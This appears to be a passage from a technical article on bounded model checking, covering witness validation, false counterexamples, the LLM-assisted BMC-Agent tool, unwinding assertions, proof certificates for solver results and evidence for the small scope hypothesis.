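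Validators can also be wrong. Ayaziová and colleagues suspected that no validator fully implemented the older witness format, and that a validator could therefore reject a valid witness or confirm an invalid one. When it is not known whether a witness is valid, SV-COMP scores validators by a vote among them, which counts only if at least two reached a verdict and at least 75% agreed.

In *Testing in Formal Verification via Witness Generation*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz (2026) do the reverse and convert failing tests into violation witnesses, so ordinary test generators can compete with verifiers on the same tasks.

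### Counterexamples that cannot happen

A validator checks a run against the program it receives. If that program models its environment poorly, the validator may confirm a run that never occurs in practice. This often happens when a tool checks functions one at a time, the usual way to keep the formulas small.

One cause of false counterexamples is a stub, a simplified stand-in for a function whose real body the check leaves out. For example, a stub for a function that returns the hour of the day might return any integer. The solver can then report a violation in which the hour is 97, a value the real function never returns. Putting the real function back, or limiting the stub to values from 0 to 23, fixes this.

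A counterexample may also use an input that no caller supplies. For example, a function that reads four bytes from position p of a buffer fails if p lies beyond the end. If every caller first checks p against the buffer's length, the counterexample shows only that the function relies on its callers for that check. Whether this is a fault depends on what other code might call the function.

Finally, a counterexample may start from an impossible state. The XML library libxml2 has a buffer structure with two pointers, and the library never clears the first without also clearing the second. A checker that starts from arbitrary memory isn't given this rule, so it can report a crash in which only the first pointer is cleared. The same problem occurs with hardware, since a register in the model may hold values that the device never produces.

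Replay doesn't catch all of these cases, because a test that begins by putting the buffer into the impossible state will crash on a real machine. To know that the fault matters, somebody also has to show that the whole program can reach that state.

### BMC-Agent: language models propose, a solver checks

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, a system that sorts real counterexamples from false ones with little human help. It uses language models to set up the checks and passes these to CBMC or Kani. The team includes Cordeiro of ESBMC and Kroening of CBMC.

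For each function, a language model proposes a contract with a precondition that callers must satisfy and a postcondition that the function must satisfy when it returns. Another agent chooses which optional checks to turn on, such as a check for unsigned overflow where a function multiplies two sizes from outside. When BMC-Agent checks a function, it replaces each function called there with a stub that may return anything the called function's postcondition allows. It handles called functions before their callers, so the contracts it needs already exist.

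The settings can change during a run. If Kani reports that the loop bound was too small, BMC-Agent raises it from 4 to 16. If Kani runs out of time, BMC-Agent tries again with shorter input sequences.

One fault often produces many counterexamples, so BMC-Agent first groups them by function and type of property. A representative of each group then goes through four stages:

1. **Reachable inputs.** BMC-Agent follows the inputs up through the chain of callers and asks at each step whether the caller could supply them.
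2. **Real callees.** It replaces the stubs with the actual functions, fixes the inputs and runs the solver again. A counterexample that relied on an impossible return value disappears.
3. **Replay.** It compiles a small test with the inputs and runs it on an ordinary Linux machine, watching for crashes.
4. **Realism audit.** Fixed rules first discard known kinds of false alarm, such as a pointer that the surrounding framework always sets. A language model then reads the contract, the test code, the counterexample and the source, and judges whether the situation could arise in use.

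The tool assigns a counterexample higher confidence if replaying it causes a crash. It does not lower that confidence or dismiss the counterexample when there is no crash, because the test machine lacks the target's memory layout and scheduler.

Sun and colleagues sum up BMC-Agent's design as "agents propose, solvers verify". That describes the search well, but in the last stage a language model judges the solver's counterexamples and can dismiss them. If the model can't decide whether a counterexample is realistic, BMC-Agent treats it as unrealistic, which could hide a real fault.

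### When a rejected counterexample may change the contract

If a false counterexample is only dismissed, the solver may return a similar one next time. BMC-Agent therefore uses a language model to propose a lasting correction, which can be different solver settings, a more exact contract for a stub, or a narrower precondition for the function under check.

The narrower precondition is the most dangerous of these. A precondition that excludes every failing input will always make the check succeed. Sun and colleagues therefore allow a precondition P to become a narrower P′ only on evidence from the callers:

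for every observed call site c and every input x that c can pass, P′(x) holds.

If this is true, none of those callers can pass an input that P′ excludes, so the change can't hide a fault they could trigger. A deterministic check, rather than a language model, rejects proposals that would exclude legitimate calls. If a proposal passes, BMC-Agent runs the solver again, up to a fixed number of rounds, and keeps the unresolved cases for later review.

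The rule covers only the callers in the code at hand, so a caller added later may pass an excluded input. It also gives no protection to a function without callers, since a condition on every call site then holds trivially. Public functions in a library or an operating system often have no callers in the code at hand, and they are also the most exposed to strange inputs.

BMC-Agent saves its findings for later runs. While checking libxml2, it found that the library's memory functions are always set before use, and recorded this as true of the whole project. This saves repeated work, but an incorrect finding would weaken many later checks.

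### Results on VibeOS

The main test was VibeOS, a hobby operating system of about 15,000 lines of C, developed with heavy use of language models. In the latest version of their paper, Sun and colleagues report results for 600 functions. The solver produced 3,670 counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. BMC-Agent sent 161 function-property pairs to the realism audit, which left 43 candidates. Sun and colleagues confirmed 21 of these.

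Even after four stages of filtering, about half of the candidates were not confirmed as faults. Without the filtering, a person would have had to review 785 groups. These counts measure false alarms but not missed faults, because they exclude any real faults among the 118 pairs that the audit removed. The group's project page, aprover, lists 12 defects and 21 properties for VibeOS, which suggests that several of the 21 share a cause.

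An earlier run covered 675 functions and produced 34 findings, which Sun and colleagues describe one by one. Sixteen crashed on replay, another 14 had a path from an entry point of the system, and 4 had neither. Of all 34 findings, 16 were in a font library that VibeOS includes from elsewhere, so those 16 are weak evidence about code written by language models.

Many of the others were checks missing from public functions. One such function copies the machine's network address into a buffer that the caller provides. The language model proposed the precondition that the buffer has room for six bytes, and the solver immediately found that a caller could still pass a null pointer. Passing one does crash the function, though many C functions, including standard ones, leave that check to the caller.

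People still need to read counterexamples closely, as the memory allocator in VibeOS shows. Its calloc function multiplies the number of items by the size of each to find how much memory to reserve, without checking for overflow. CBMC first reported only that the memory-clearing loop could run more than four times. BMC-Agent classed this report as false, narrowed the precondition and ran CBMC again, even though the code contained no callers of calloc whose behaviour could have justified the change.

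The second counterexample had 2⁶³ items of size 0. Sun and colleagues present it as an overflow, but 2⁶³ × 0 is 0, so nothing overflows. The replay crashed because the test then used the empty block as an array of 2⁶³ elements. The function does overflow on other inputs. For example, 2³² items of size 2³² need 2⁶⁴ bytes, which wraps round to 0 in 64 bits. Somebody had independently reported this fault to the VibeOS project. BMC-Agent had found the right function, but this run did not demonstrate the fault.

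In the earlier run, BMC-Agent also treated loop warnings inconsistently. It dismissed a warning that the loop in calloc could exceed the bound, but counted the same kind of warning as a finding in a function that loads program files, because a malicious file can declare a huge number of entries. Such a file may well hang the system, but the solver had established only that the loop could run more than four times.

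### What the separate parts contribute

BMC-Agent finds some faults only when a particular part of it is active. With the overflow check on, CBMC found the calloc fault in one pass, with 2⁶³ items of size 2, whose product wraps round. The same kind of setting exposed a fault in a Linux driver for Realtek network cards that CBMC misses with its default settings. A 32-bit addition wraps round and defeats a bounds check, so a program with network administrator rights can read and write the card's registers at arbitrary positions.

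The filters matter most in mature code. In one libxml2 file that handles text encodings, CBMC produced 127 counterexamples, and BMC-Agent confirmed no faults. The audit can still accept a false counterexample. It classified the impossible libxml2 buffer state described above as realistic after the replay crashed, and people found the error only by tracing how the library sets the two pointers.

Real faults remained in heavily tested software too. The project page listed 57 in real-world programs, and the group had reproduced 56 of them with sanitizers. The latest version of the paper reports 68. The largest cluster, with 31 faults, was in U-Boot, which starts up embedded devices. Another was in the interface through which programs send commands to Amazon's AI chips. The maintainers of jq, a tool for processing JSON data, accepted two reports as security advisories.

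### Claude's C Compiler, and a rival that reasons without a solver

Claude's C Compiler is a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote entirely in Rust. Sun and colleagues reported 25 faults in it. In 24 of them, certain inputs to a function would make the program stop with an error, typically because the function reads or writes past the end of a buffer.

Yet no existing path through the compiler triggers any of the 24, because every current caller keeps the position within bounds. Sun and colleagues count them as real faults under a security standard, arguing that outsiders can reach the functions with a crafted file. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding, since a crafted file would reach the functions only through these callers. Under their other two standards, BMC-Agent labels all 24 as latent, which seems the better description because a future caller that doesn't keep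 the position within bounds could trigger them.

The remaining fault is an error under every standard. A function should round a number up to a multiple of another, but it returns the number unchanged if the result would be too large. When rounding the largest 64-bit number up to a multiple of 8, it returns that same number, which has a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. The function doesn't crash, so only a contract that states the correct result can reveal the fault.

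Such contracts can also be wrong. For code that handles extended-precision floating-point numbers, the language model generated contracts that got the compiler's byte layout wrong, which produced four counterexamples. The code did break those contracts, as the solver reported, but the realism audit removed all four counterexamples.

Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) worked on the same compiler in *FM-Agent*. They give its size as 143,000 lines, while Sun and colleagues give 50,000. FM-Agent also has a language model infer contracts, but the model itself then reasons about whether each function meets its contract. Sun and colleagues consider this effective for logic errors but unreliable for arithmetic and memory safety. They are describing a competitor, but the evidence does differ, because a satisfying assignment gives concrete values to replay and a model's argument that a function is wrong may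 not.

### The faults it did not confirm

On VibeOS, BMC-Agent confirmed no faults in the class that covers API contracts and the order of calls, which includes violations of rules such as "never send when closed". This doesn't show that VibeOS has none. A likely reason that BMC-Agent confirmed none is that it checks one function at a time against conditions on its inputs and outputs, while checking a rule about order usually requires a monitor that records what happened in earlier calls.

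The method also misses faults that need more loop passes than the bound allows (four in the earlier run on VibeOS). And if a language model proposes a contract that permits faulty behaviour, there is no counterexample to examine. Sun and colleagues call this the main way their system fails, and BMC-Agent can't detect it. Its "verified clean" verdict therefore depends on both the bound and the contract.

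## What a silent result establishes

If no values satisfy the formula, the tool prints a message such as "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". This means that no modelled run within the bound, starting from inputs that meet the stated assumptions, violates the encoded property. Readers can easily mistake this for a proof that the program is correct.

### The exact claim

For a check in Kani or CBMC, Delmas and colleagues write the formula as

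SSA(Pₖ) ∧ (¬φ₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬φₘ).

Here Pₖ is the loop-free program the tool makes by copying each loop body up to the bound k, SSA(Pₖ) is its translation into equations, and φ₁ to φₘ are the assertions. A solution is a run of Pₖ on which at least one assertion fails. If the formula has no solution, all the assertions hold on every run of Pₖ.

Testing can't show that a property holds on every execution within the bound. In an example on ESBMC's *Usage* page, two threads each add 1 to a shared counter ten times, holding a lock during each addition, and the program then asserts that the counter is 20. Allowing at most two context switches per thread, ESBMC checked 612 interleavings and reported success. A test would have run only the interleaving the scheduler chose.

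Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, describes BMC as a compromise between usability and exhaustiveness. The user limits the size of the input and the length of the run, and the tool covers everything within those limits. Reinhard adds that a fault may appear only with a bigger input or a longer run, and that state explosion usually makes only small inputs feasible.

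A silent result covers only *modelled* runs within the bound. A stub that allows too much causes false counterexamples, like the hour of 97 earlier, but one that is too restrictive makes the check miss real faults. If the stand-in for the clock never returns 23, the check misses any fault that occurs only at that hour, and the output gives no sign that the hour was left out.

Assumptions about inputs also narrow the claim. The Kani harness for Firecracker's greatest-common-divisor function assumes that both numbers are positive, then asserts that the result is not 0. The function returns 0 when both numbers are 0, but the harness excludes that case. This exclusion is sensible, but a careless one would look the same in the output. Contradictory assumptions exclude every input, so the check passes vacuously.

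Finally, the result covers only the encoded property. Kani's *Soundness* page lists the faults that the tool checks for by default, such as arithmetic overflow, invalid pointers and out-of-bounds array accesses. It also lists faults that Kani does not detect, including data races, since Kani handles only sequential code. The session program's monitor checks only for sends in a closed session, so it would not detect a message to the wrong person.

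### The session program at bounds of 10, 256 and 257

The table shows how much of the session program a check covers at three bounds, where one step is one pass of the loop. The program can reach 513 states in total, counting the monitor's error variable as part of the state.

| Bound | Patterns of sending and idling | Patterns that close the session | States within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
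| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 11 | silent |
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 1 | 257 | silent |
| 257 | 2²⁵⁷ | 258 | 258 | counterexample |

At a bound of 10, the counter can't pass 10, so the session stays open on every run. Because the rule restricts only closed sessions, the check has not yet tested it.

At a bound of 256 passes, exactly one pattern closes the session, and only on the last pass, which leaves no pass for an illegal send. The silent result is correct, because no run of 256 passes breaks the rule. But a repaired program that checked the mark before each send would also give a silent result at this bound and every smaller one, so these searches cannot distinguish the faulty program from the repaired one.

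A tool that starts at bound 0 and raises the bound by one each time returns 257 silent results before it finds the fault. Logically, these results establish nothing about the next bound, even though it would be natural to grow more confident with each one.

### How an unwinding assertion works

For some programs, a tool can check whether the bound was high enough. It does this with an *unwinding assertion*, which it places after the last copy of the loop body. With a bound of two, "while (condition) body" becomes:

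```
if (condition) {
    body
    if (condition) {
        body
        assert not condition
    }
}
```

A run that needs fewer than two passes never reaches the assertion. If it needs exactly two, the condition is false at the assertion, so the assertion holds. If it needs a third, the condition is still true there, and the assertion fails.

The solver treats the unwinding assertion like any other. If the assertion fails on some run, the bound was too low. If it fails on no run, the unrolled program includes every run of the original, and a silent result holds at any depth. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* notes that CBMC's check then also gives a worst-case limit on how long the program runs.

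Suppose the session program stopped after 200 passes instead of looping forever. CBMC would need a bound of 201, just as a loop of 100 passes needs 101. The unwinding assertion would then pass, and the silent result would cover all 2²⁰⁰ patterns. The counter could never exceed 200, so the session could never close, and the program would obey the rule on every run, not just up to a certain depth.

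The Kani tutorial *Loops, unwinding, and bounds* uses a loop that writes zeros into a buffer of up to ten bytes but mistakenly goes one position too far. With a bound of 1, the unwinding assertion fails and Kani marks the other 66 checks "undetermined". The assertion still fails with a bound of 10. With a bound of 11, it passes and Kani reports the real fault, an index out of bounds. Eleven is enough because the eleventh pass stops at the faulty write, so only ten passes finish.

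Once the programmer corrects the loop, every check passes, but the result holds only for buffers of up to ten bytes. The harness sets this limit, and an unwinding assertion can't test it. The check would miss a fault that needed a buffer of eleven bytes, even though it was complete for the loop it was given. The limit can often be raised, and in the tutorial a check with a limit of 100 took about 3.8 seconds.

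An unwinding assertion can also fail on a correct program that always stops. In an example from ESBMC's documentation, a loop subtracts 1 from an arbitrary unsigned number x until x is 0, and the program then asserts that x is 0. That assertion holds for every starting value, but with a bound of 3, ESBMC reports a violation in a run that starts at 3,170,305, subtracts 1 twice and then fails the unwinding assertion. To satisfy the unwinding assertion for every 32-bit number, the tool would need more than four billion copies of the loop body.

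In that trace, a bound of 3 allowed only two subtractions, so a user who wants ESBMC to reach the 257th send of the session program may have to ask for 258 passes. Trying a slightly higher bound takes little extra work and guards against differences in how tools count passes.

### Loops that never end

The session program's loop condition is always true, so the program loops forever. After the last copy of the loop body, the tool asserts that the condition is false. This assertion fails on any run that gets that far, such as one that idles on every pass, and raising the bound only moves it further along. It would also fail on the repaired version of the program, although that version never breaks the rule.

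Programs with rules about order, such as servers, device drivers and controllers, often wait for an event, handle it and wait again. A rule such as "never send when closed" applies for as long as the program runs. Unwinding assertions are most useful for functions that process an array and return, but these functions seldom have rules about order.

A user can turn off the unwinding assertion and accept a result that holds only up to the bound. Proving the rule for every depth requires a further argument, such as k-induction or a known completeness threshold.

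Another common approach is to write a harness that runs the loop body a fixed number of times, say ten. The unwinding assertion then passes and the tool reports a complete check, but the check is complete only for sessions of ten events. The bound has moved from the tool's settings into the harness, where a reader of the final report is less likely to notice it.

CBMC makes one exception. By default, it replaces an empty endless loop, `while(1){}`, with an assumption that ends the run there, according to Debian's *cbmc* manual page. Embedded programs often use such a loop to halt. In a single-threaded program, the replacement hides no behavior, because the loop does nothing and never exits.

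### With the assertions off

If the user switches unwinding assertions off, CBMC discards any run that needs more passes through a loop than the bound allows. *CBMC Algorithm*, a set of course notes from DePaul University, gives the example of a loop that counts from x up to a larger number y. A second counter, z, starts at 0 and grows by 1 on each pass, and after the loop the program asserts that z is positive. With a bound of three, CBMC replaces the loop with three copies of its body, followed by a test for whether another pass is due. If one is, the run reaches the statement "assume false", and CBMC discards it.

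No run can satisfy that assumption, so at that point the tool discards every run in which y exceeds x by more than 3. The final assertion also holds for those runs, but the tool would accept the assertion "z is at most 3" as well, which fails in the original program when x is 0 and y is 4. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe BMC in this form as a method that "only refutes, and does not prove."

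The effect on code after a loop can be even worse, because the search may never reach that code. The CProver manual has an example in which a loop runs 10,000 times and the program then reaches `assert(0)`, an assertion that always fails. With a small bound and no unwinding assertion, none of the runs CBMC checks gets past the loop, so CBMC reports no violation even though the real program fails every time.

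CBMC's *partial loops* option lets a run leave the loop when the bound runs out, even if the loop condition still holds, so the search can reach the failing assertion. But such a run may not exist in the original program. If the user also keeps unwinding assertions on, the trace shows whether the run cut a loop short. A counterexample with no failed unwinding assertion doesn't depend on cutting a loop short.

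Partial loops don't make a silent result more trustworthy. Suppose the program asserts after the loop that its counter i is not 10,000. With a bound of five, runs that leave the loop early have a much smaller i, so the assertion passes, even though i is always 10,000 at that point in the real program.

### What the tools do by default

CBMC has enabled unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0, according to its Debian and Ubuntu manual pages. The CProver manual's page on loops, last changed in February 2026, still says CBMC can "optionally" insert them, which was true of older versions. A published result that gives a bound but no version number is therefore ambiguous, because with version 5 and no further options, the result held only up to the bound.

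A user can also turn off this default by accident. Unwinding assertions belong to a group of "standard checks", with the checks for pointers, array bounds and division by zero, and a single option switches off the whole group. A user who wants to check only a temporal rule might use that option to remove unrelated warnings and lose the check on the bound as well. According to another page of the CProver manual, CBMC prints a warning when a user sets a bound without unwinding assertions or allows partial loops.

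If the user sets no bound, CBMC tries to work one out and may never stop. Martin reported in the forum post *Detecting deep bugs with CBMC* that version 5.32.1 kept unwinding a loop whose limit it couldn't determine. CBMC's starter kit avoids this by setting the bound to 1, according to the project's page *What is loop unwinding?* With a bound that low, CBMC reports a failure on most loops if unwinding assertions are on, but if they are off, it produces a silent result that covers almost nothing.

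ESBMC also inserts unwinding assertions in its ordinary mode, as the subtraction example shows. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* page describes two other modes that raise the bound step by step. The "falsification" mode replaces unwinding assertions with assumptions, so it can find faults but can't prove their absence. The "incremental" mode searches for a violation in the same way, then checks separately whether it has fully unrolled every loop. Both stop at a bound of 50 by default, so on the session program neither would reach the 257th send unless the user raised this limit.

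Kani is the strictest of the three. Its documentation states that results are sound only if all unwinding assertions pass, and Kani reports the whole check as failed if one does not. Without a bound, Kani never produced a result for the tutorial's loop. The tutorial suggests setting a default bound of 1 for a whole project, so that every check ends and developers have to choose a proper bound wherever there is a loop.

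### Five outcomes that can look like a pass

A summary that lists only the violations found merges several very different outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | Modelled runs covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved for every depth | A further argument, such as k-induction, succeeded | All, even if a loop never ends | The repaired session program, with a suitable proof |
| Complete for the loops present | The tool unrolled every loop fully, and all unwinding assertions passed | All, for the input sizes that the harness allows | A session that stops after 200 passes |
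| Silent up to k | The solver found no violation, but longer runs may exist | Those within the bound | The session program at a bound of 256 |
| Timed out | Time or memory ran out before the solver answered | None | Firecracker's greatest-common-divisor function at a bound of 94 |
| Not analysed | The tool could not read or translate the code | None | A Rust function that contains inline assembly, in Kani |

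A tool that raises the bound step by step may complete several bounds before it times out. The result is then silent up to the last bound the tool completed.

These distinctions can greatly change the apparent pass rate. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran ESBMC on 8,918 C++ programs with unwinding assertions off. It found violations in 2,058 and none within the bound in 1,501. It timed out on 3,036 and could not analyse the other 2,323. Only 17% of the programs gave a silent result, but subtracting the violations from the total would give a pass rate of 77%.

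Even a "successful" result can include vacuous passes. Kani's *Verification results* page includes a sample summary in which none of 786 checks failed, but 41 were "unreachable", meaning that no run reaches the line being checked.

### Checking the solver's "no"

Anybody can replay a counterexample, but a silent result comes with nothing to run, so a bug in the solver could produce a false "no" that looks exactly like a true one. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), a paper on checking solvers' answers, makes this point about SAT solvers and therefore recommends that a solver produce a proof of unsatisfiability along with its answer.

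Such a proof is a list of *clauses*, which are conditions joined by "or". Take the formula

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b).

No values of a and b satisfy the formula, and a proof needs only two lines. The first line is the clause b. To verify it, a checker sets b to false. The first clause of the formula then forces a to be true, which makes the second clause fail. So b must be true, and the checker adds the clause b to the formula. The second line is the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction. With b true, the third clause forces a to be true, which makes the fourth clause fail and completes the proof.

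The proof checker only derives values that earlier clauses force, without guessing or backtracking, so it can be much simpler than the solver. DRAT, the most widely supported format for proofs of unsatisfiability, also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add some clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The SAT competitions required DRAT by 2016.

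A proof checker can have bugs too. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* describes a two-stage process. A fast, ordinary checker first validates the proof and writes out an optimized version with hints. A second checker, which has been formally proved correct, then verifies this version against the original formula. The first checker can prioritize speed because its mistakes can't make the second accept an invalid proof.

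An SMT solver may decide a formula about bit-vectors by translating it into true/false variables and calling a SAT solver, whose proof covers only the translated formula. *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019) presents three ways to build that proof into a larger one about the original bit-vectors, so that an independent checker can verify the whole argument.

CBMC can write its formula to a file in the standard format for SAT solvers, so a user can pass it to a solver that produces proofs. The user still has to know exactly what the proof checker guarantees. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) identifies a weakness in an earlier method for certifying a related kind of program. That method relied on the checker DRAT-trim for a guarantee that DRAT-trim doesn't give.

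### From the formula back to the program

A proof of unsatisfiability covers only the formula, not the tool's translation of the program into that formula. Suppose a tool modelled the session program's counter as an unbounded integer. As noted earlier, the formula would then have no solution at any bound. A solver could produce a correct proof of this, and a certified checker could accept it, even though the real program would break the rule on the 257th send.

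Trust in a silent result therefore also depends on the code that copies the loops, models memory and writes the equations. This code is large and has to reproduce many details of the source language. Mathematical proofs about the method don't show that the code is correct. Wang and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check the central theorems behind ESBMC's function contracts, but they state that the theorems validate the algorithm, not the C++ code that implements it. The Lean model also leaves out loop unrolling and C's memory model. They tested the C++ code instead, by planting faults in programs and checking that ESBMC found them.

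Kani's documentation also warns that CBMC, which Kani depends on, "may contain bugs". The developers keep Kani on a fixed version of CBMC and rerun CBMC's own tests. They also list known ways Kani can go wrong. By default, 16 bits of each pointer identify an object, so if a program allocates more than 65,536 objects, the identifiers may wrap around and the program may behave incorrectly in the model. An experimental option that restricts which functions a pointer may call can exclude valid targets and so hide real failures.

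### Wrong "safe" verdicts

Verifier competitions reveal such errors because the organizers know the expected verdict for each task. In SV-COMP, a verifier gains two points for a correct "safe" verdict that a validator confirms and loses 32 for a wrong one, twice the penalty for a false alarm. This is a strong incentive to answer "unknown" when in doubt, yet very few verifiers give only valid results, as the Masaryk University slides showed.

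The competition also accepts *correctness witnesses*, in which a verifier supplies facts such as loop invariants to support a "safe" verdict. These are harder to check than violation witnesses. Beyer and Strejček report that a validator may spend five minutes of processor time on each, more than three times the limit for a violation witness. In 2026 the competition did not support correctness witnesses for memory safety in C or for several other categories, including the main one on floating-point programs. In those categories, the competition can detect a wrong "safe" verdict only by comparing it with the expected verdict, which a developer checking new code does not have.

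Verifiers can make errors much more often on unfamiliar kinds of code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight verifiers on 912 C programs that implement neural networks or parts of them. They used the settings each tool's developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%, and gave no definite verdict on the rest. So roughly one in five definite verdicts was wrong, counting both false alarms and wrong "safe" verdicts.

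An example from Manino and colleagues shows why such code is difficult to verify. Over the real numbers, the function x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x ≈ 15.000003. A tool that reasoned about real numbers would report that the property holds, but the compiled program would violate it. Publishing such cases helps. Manino and colleagues found that most of the tools improved dramatically in the year after an earlier version of their benchmark came out.

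Verifiers have also given wrong verdicts on industrial code. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) reports bugs in most of the verifiers it compared. One of them, 2LS, declared a faulty program safe when it used k-induction, a method meant to prove programs correct at every depth. CBMC made the opposite error, producing false counterexamples on code that another tool had preprocessed.

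Developers of verification tools increasingly look for these bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, an analysis tool for C. Fuzzing also uncovered errors in commercial tools that check whether a chip design matches a C program, including some that undermined the tools' guarantees. Companies use those tools' verdicts to approve designs for production.

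*The FormAI Dataset* (2023) describes a large collection of C programs that a language model generated for ESBMC to label with their faults. Running ESBMC on them also exposed seven bugs in ESBMC itself, which its developers fixed, and bugs in CBMC and the Clang compiler.

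## How deep violations lie, and how bounds are chosen

People who rely on a small bound assume that most faults show up early in a run. If that is true, finding no counterexample within the bound makes a deeper fault less likely, though it proves nothing about longer runs. Experiments support the assumption for some kinds of code, but faults in counters and timers regularly show up only later.

### The small scope hypothesis

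Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, called this assumption the *small scope hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that most faults have a small counterexample, so checking all small cases will find most faults. Jackson designed Alloy, a language for describing software designs, whose tool checks a design against every case up to a chosen size, the *scope*. With a scope of 5, the tool considers at most five network nodes, five packets and so on. Even at this scope, a single relation among five objects can take 2²⁵ forms, about 34 million, and a tester would try only a few of them.

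Scope limits the size of the data, and the bound k limits the length of the run. The two are closely linked when a loop goes through a list one item at a time, because a list of five items takes five passes. They are not linked in a program that keeps running. The session program, for example, stores only a counter and a mark, but it takes 257 sends to reach its fault.

*Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) suggests why the hypothesis often holds. It is hard to believe that a five-line routine that deletes an item from a linked list could work on every list of up to 1,007 items and then fail on one of 1,008. The paper's proof technique shows, for some programs, that any failing input must be small. This explains why the hypothesis holds for programs that do essentially the same thing on a smaller version of their input. The session program is different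 because removing any one send from its failing run leaves 256 sends that obey the rule.

### Planted faults in data structures

The main test of the hypothesis is *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003). Marinov, Andoni and colleagues took ten Java data structures and made between 205 and 297 altered versions of each, with a small change in each version, such as a different operator, variable or method call. Their tool then generated every valid input up to a given size and compared the altered version's output with the original's. For example, there are 15 search trees with at most three nodes and values from 1 to 3, so testing the removal method on each tree with each of the three values takes 45 tests.

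The table shows the share of altered versions that these tests detected, for four of the structures and on average:

| Data structure | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 58.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Search tree | 26.1% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 92.6% | 98.5% |
| Heap in an array | 39.1% | 43.8% | 69.7% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Red-black tree | 5.5% | 28.7% | 61.1% | 78.2% | 87.4% |
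| Average of all ten | 27.9% | 56.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 93.6% |

When Marinov and colleagues tested seven of the structures up to size 7, the detection rate rose by about seven percentage points for the heap in an array and by less than three for each of the others. The true detection rates are probably higher than the table suggests, because some changes had no effect on what the program does, so no test could detect them. They inspected undetected versions of one structure, and all of those behaved the same as the original program.

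They also compared these tests with the same number of tests drawn at random from inputs up to one size larger. The random tests detected fewer altered versions for five structures, more for two and the same number for three. So trying every small case was often better than sampling from slightly bigger ones.

Tests can run every line of code and still miss a fault. In an altered version of the search tree's removal method, the loop that moves down the tree goes to the wrong node. Trees of up to four nodes exercise every line and branch of the method, but the loop never runs more than once on them, and its first pass gives the right result. On a certain tree of five nodes, the altered version loops forever.

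These results are good evidence for code that processes a data structure and returns, but weaker evidence about rules on the order of events, because each test made a single method call on a ready-made structure. The kinds of change also left out some deep faults, such as those caused by making a counter narrower.

### How few thread switches expose a fault

Similar evidence exists for the number of thread switches in programs with several threads. A *preemption* is a switch away from a thread that could have continued, rather than one that has finished or has to wait. If neither thread ever has to wait, two threads of ten statements each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, of which only 182 involve two preemptions or fewer (2 with none, 18 with one and 162 with two).

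Musuvathi and Qadeer, in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, published in 2007, proved that this number stays manageable in longer programs. Suppose a program has n threads, each of which takes at most s steps and may have to wait at b of them. Then the number of runs with c preemptions is at most

C(ns, c) × (nb + c)!

The first factor counts the ways to place the preemptions, and the second counts the orders in which the resulting stretches of execution can run. For a fixed c, their product grows polynomially with s, whereas the total number of interleavings grows exponentially.

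Their tools explored all runs without preemptions, then all runs with one, and so on. They found 16 faults in five programs, including a library used in Windows. Three faults needed no preemption, seven needed one, five needed two and one needed three. Seven were known faults that the programs' developers considered subtle, and the other nine were new.

The nine new faults came from the two largest programs, which the tools couldn't search completely, so they may have missed faults there that need many preemptions. The results for four smaller programs are more reassuring because the tools could explore all their states. In each, runs with at most eight preemptions reached over 90% of the states.

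A fault that needs few preemptions may still need a long run, because the method doesn't limit the number of steps between switches. Musuvathi and Qadeer argue that limiting the number of steps works badly for threads that share memory, because each step is a single read or write and it can take thousands of steps to reach any interesting behavior.

The limit needed to find a fault also depends on which switches a tool counts. In one of the new faults, the main thread deletes a communication channel while another thread is still using it. The failing run has one preemption and six other switches, so a tool that counts every switch would need a limit of seven to find it.

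### Code written by language models

Both studies are about two decades old and used code written by people. No one seems to have published a measurement of how deep the faults lie in code written by language models. BMC-Agent's findings in VibeOS can't provide one, because a search limited to four passes finds only faults that appear within them.

The closest evidence concerns a different kind of limit. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, examined 6,988 AI-written GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. All of them had passed tests that compared their output with a reference program's on random inputs. Biberstein and colleagues chose one position in the output and used a solver to check whether the kernel and the reference program agree there for every possible input. They found faults in 600 kernels and showed that 1,646 were correct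 at every output position.

In one faulty kernel, a loop stops one pass too early, so a sum includes only half of the values it should. The next operation maps large negative numbers to almost zero, which hides the mistake on typical inputs. Across 400,000 sampled output positions, the kernel's output never differed from the reference program's by more than 0.0005, and the test allowed 0.01.

Biberstein and colleagues examined 226 faults more closely, and all but 13 showed up at every output position they sampled. Checking a few positions would therefore find most of these faults, much as the small scope hypothesis predicts. But this result provides no evidence about depth, because their method handles only programs that perform the same operations whatever the input values, so no run goes deeper than another.

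### Faults that are deep by construction

Some faults can't appear early because the program has to count up to them. With a 16-bit counter, the session program would first break its rule on send 65,537 instead of send 257, although the code would look almost the same. A log with room for 10,000 entries can't overflow before entry 10,001. Other faults need a very long input, which in one known case was about 20 megabytes.

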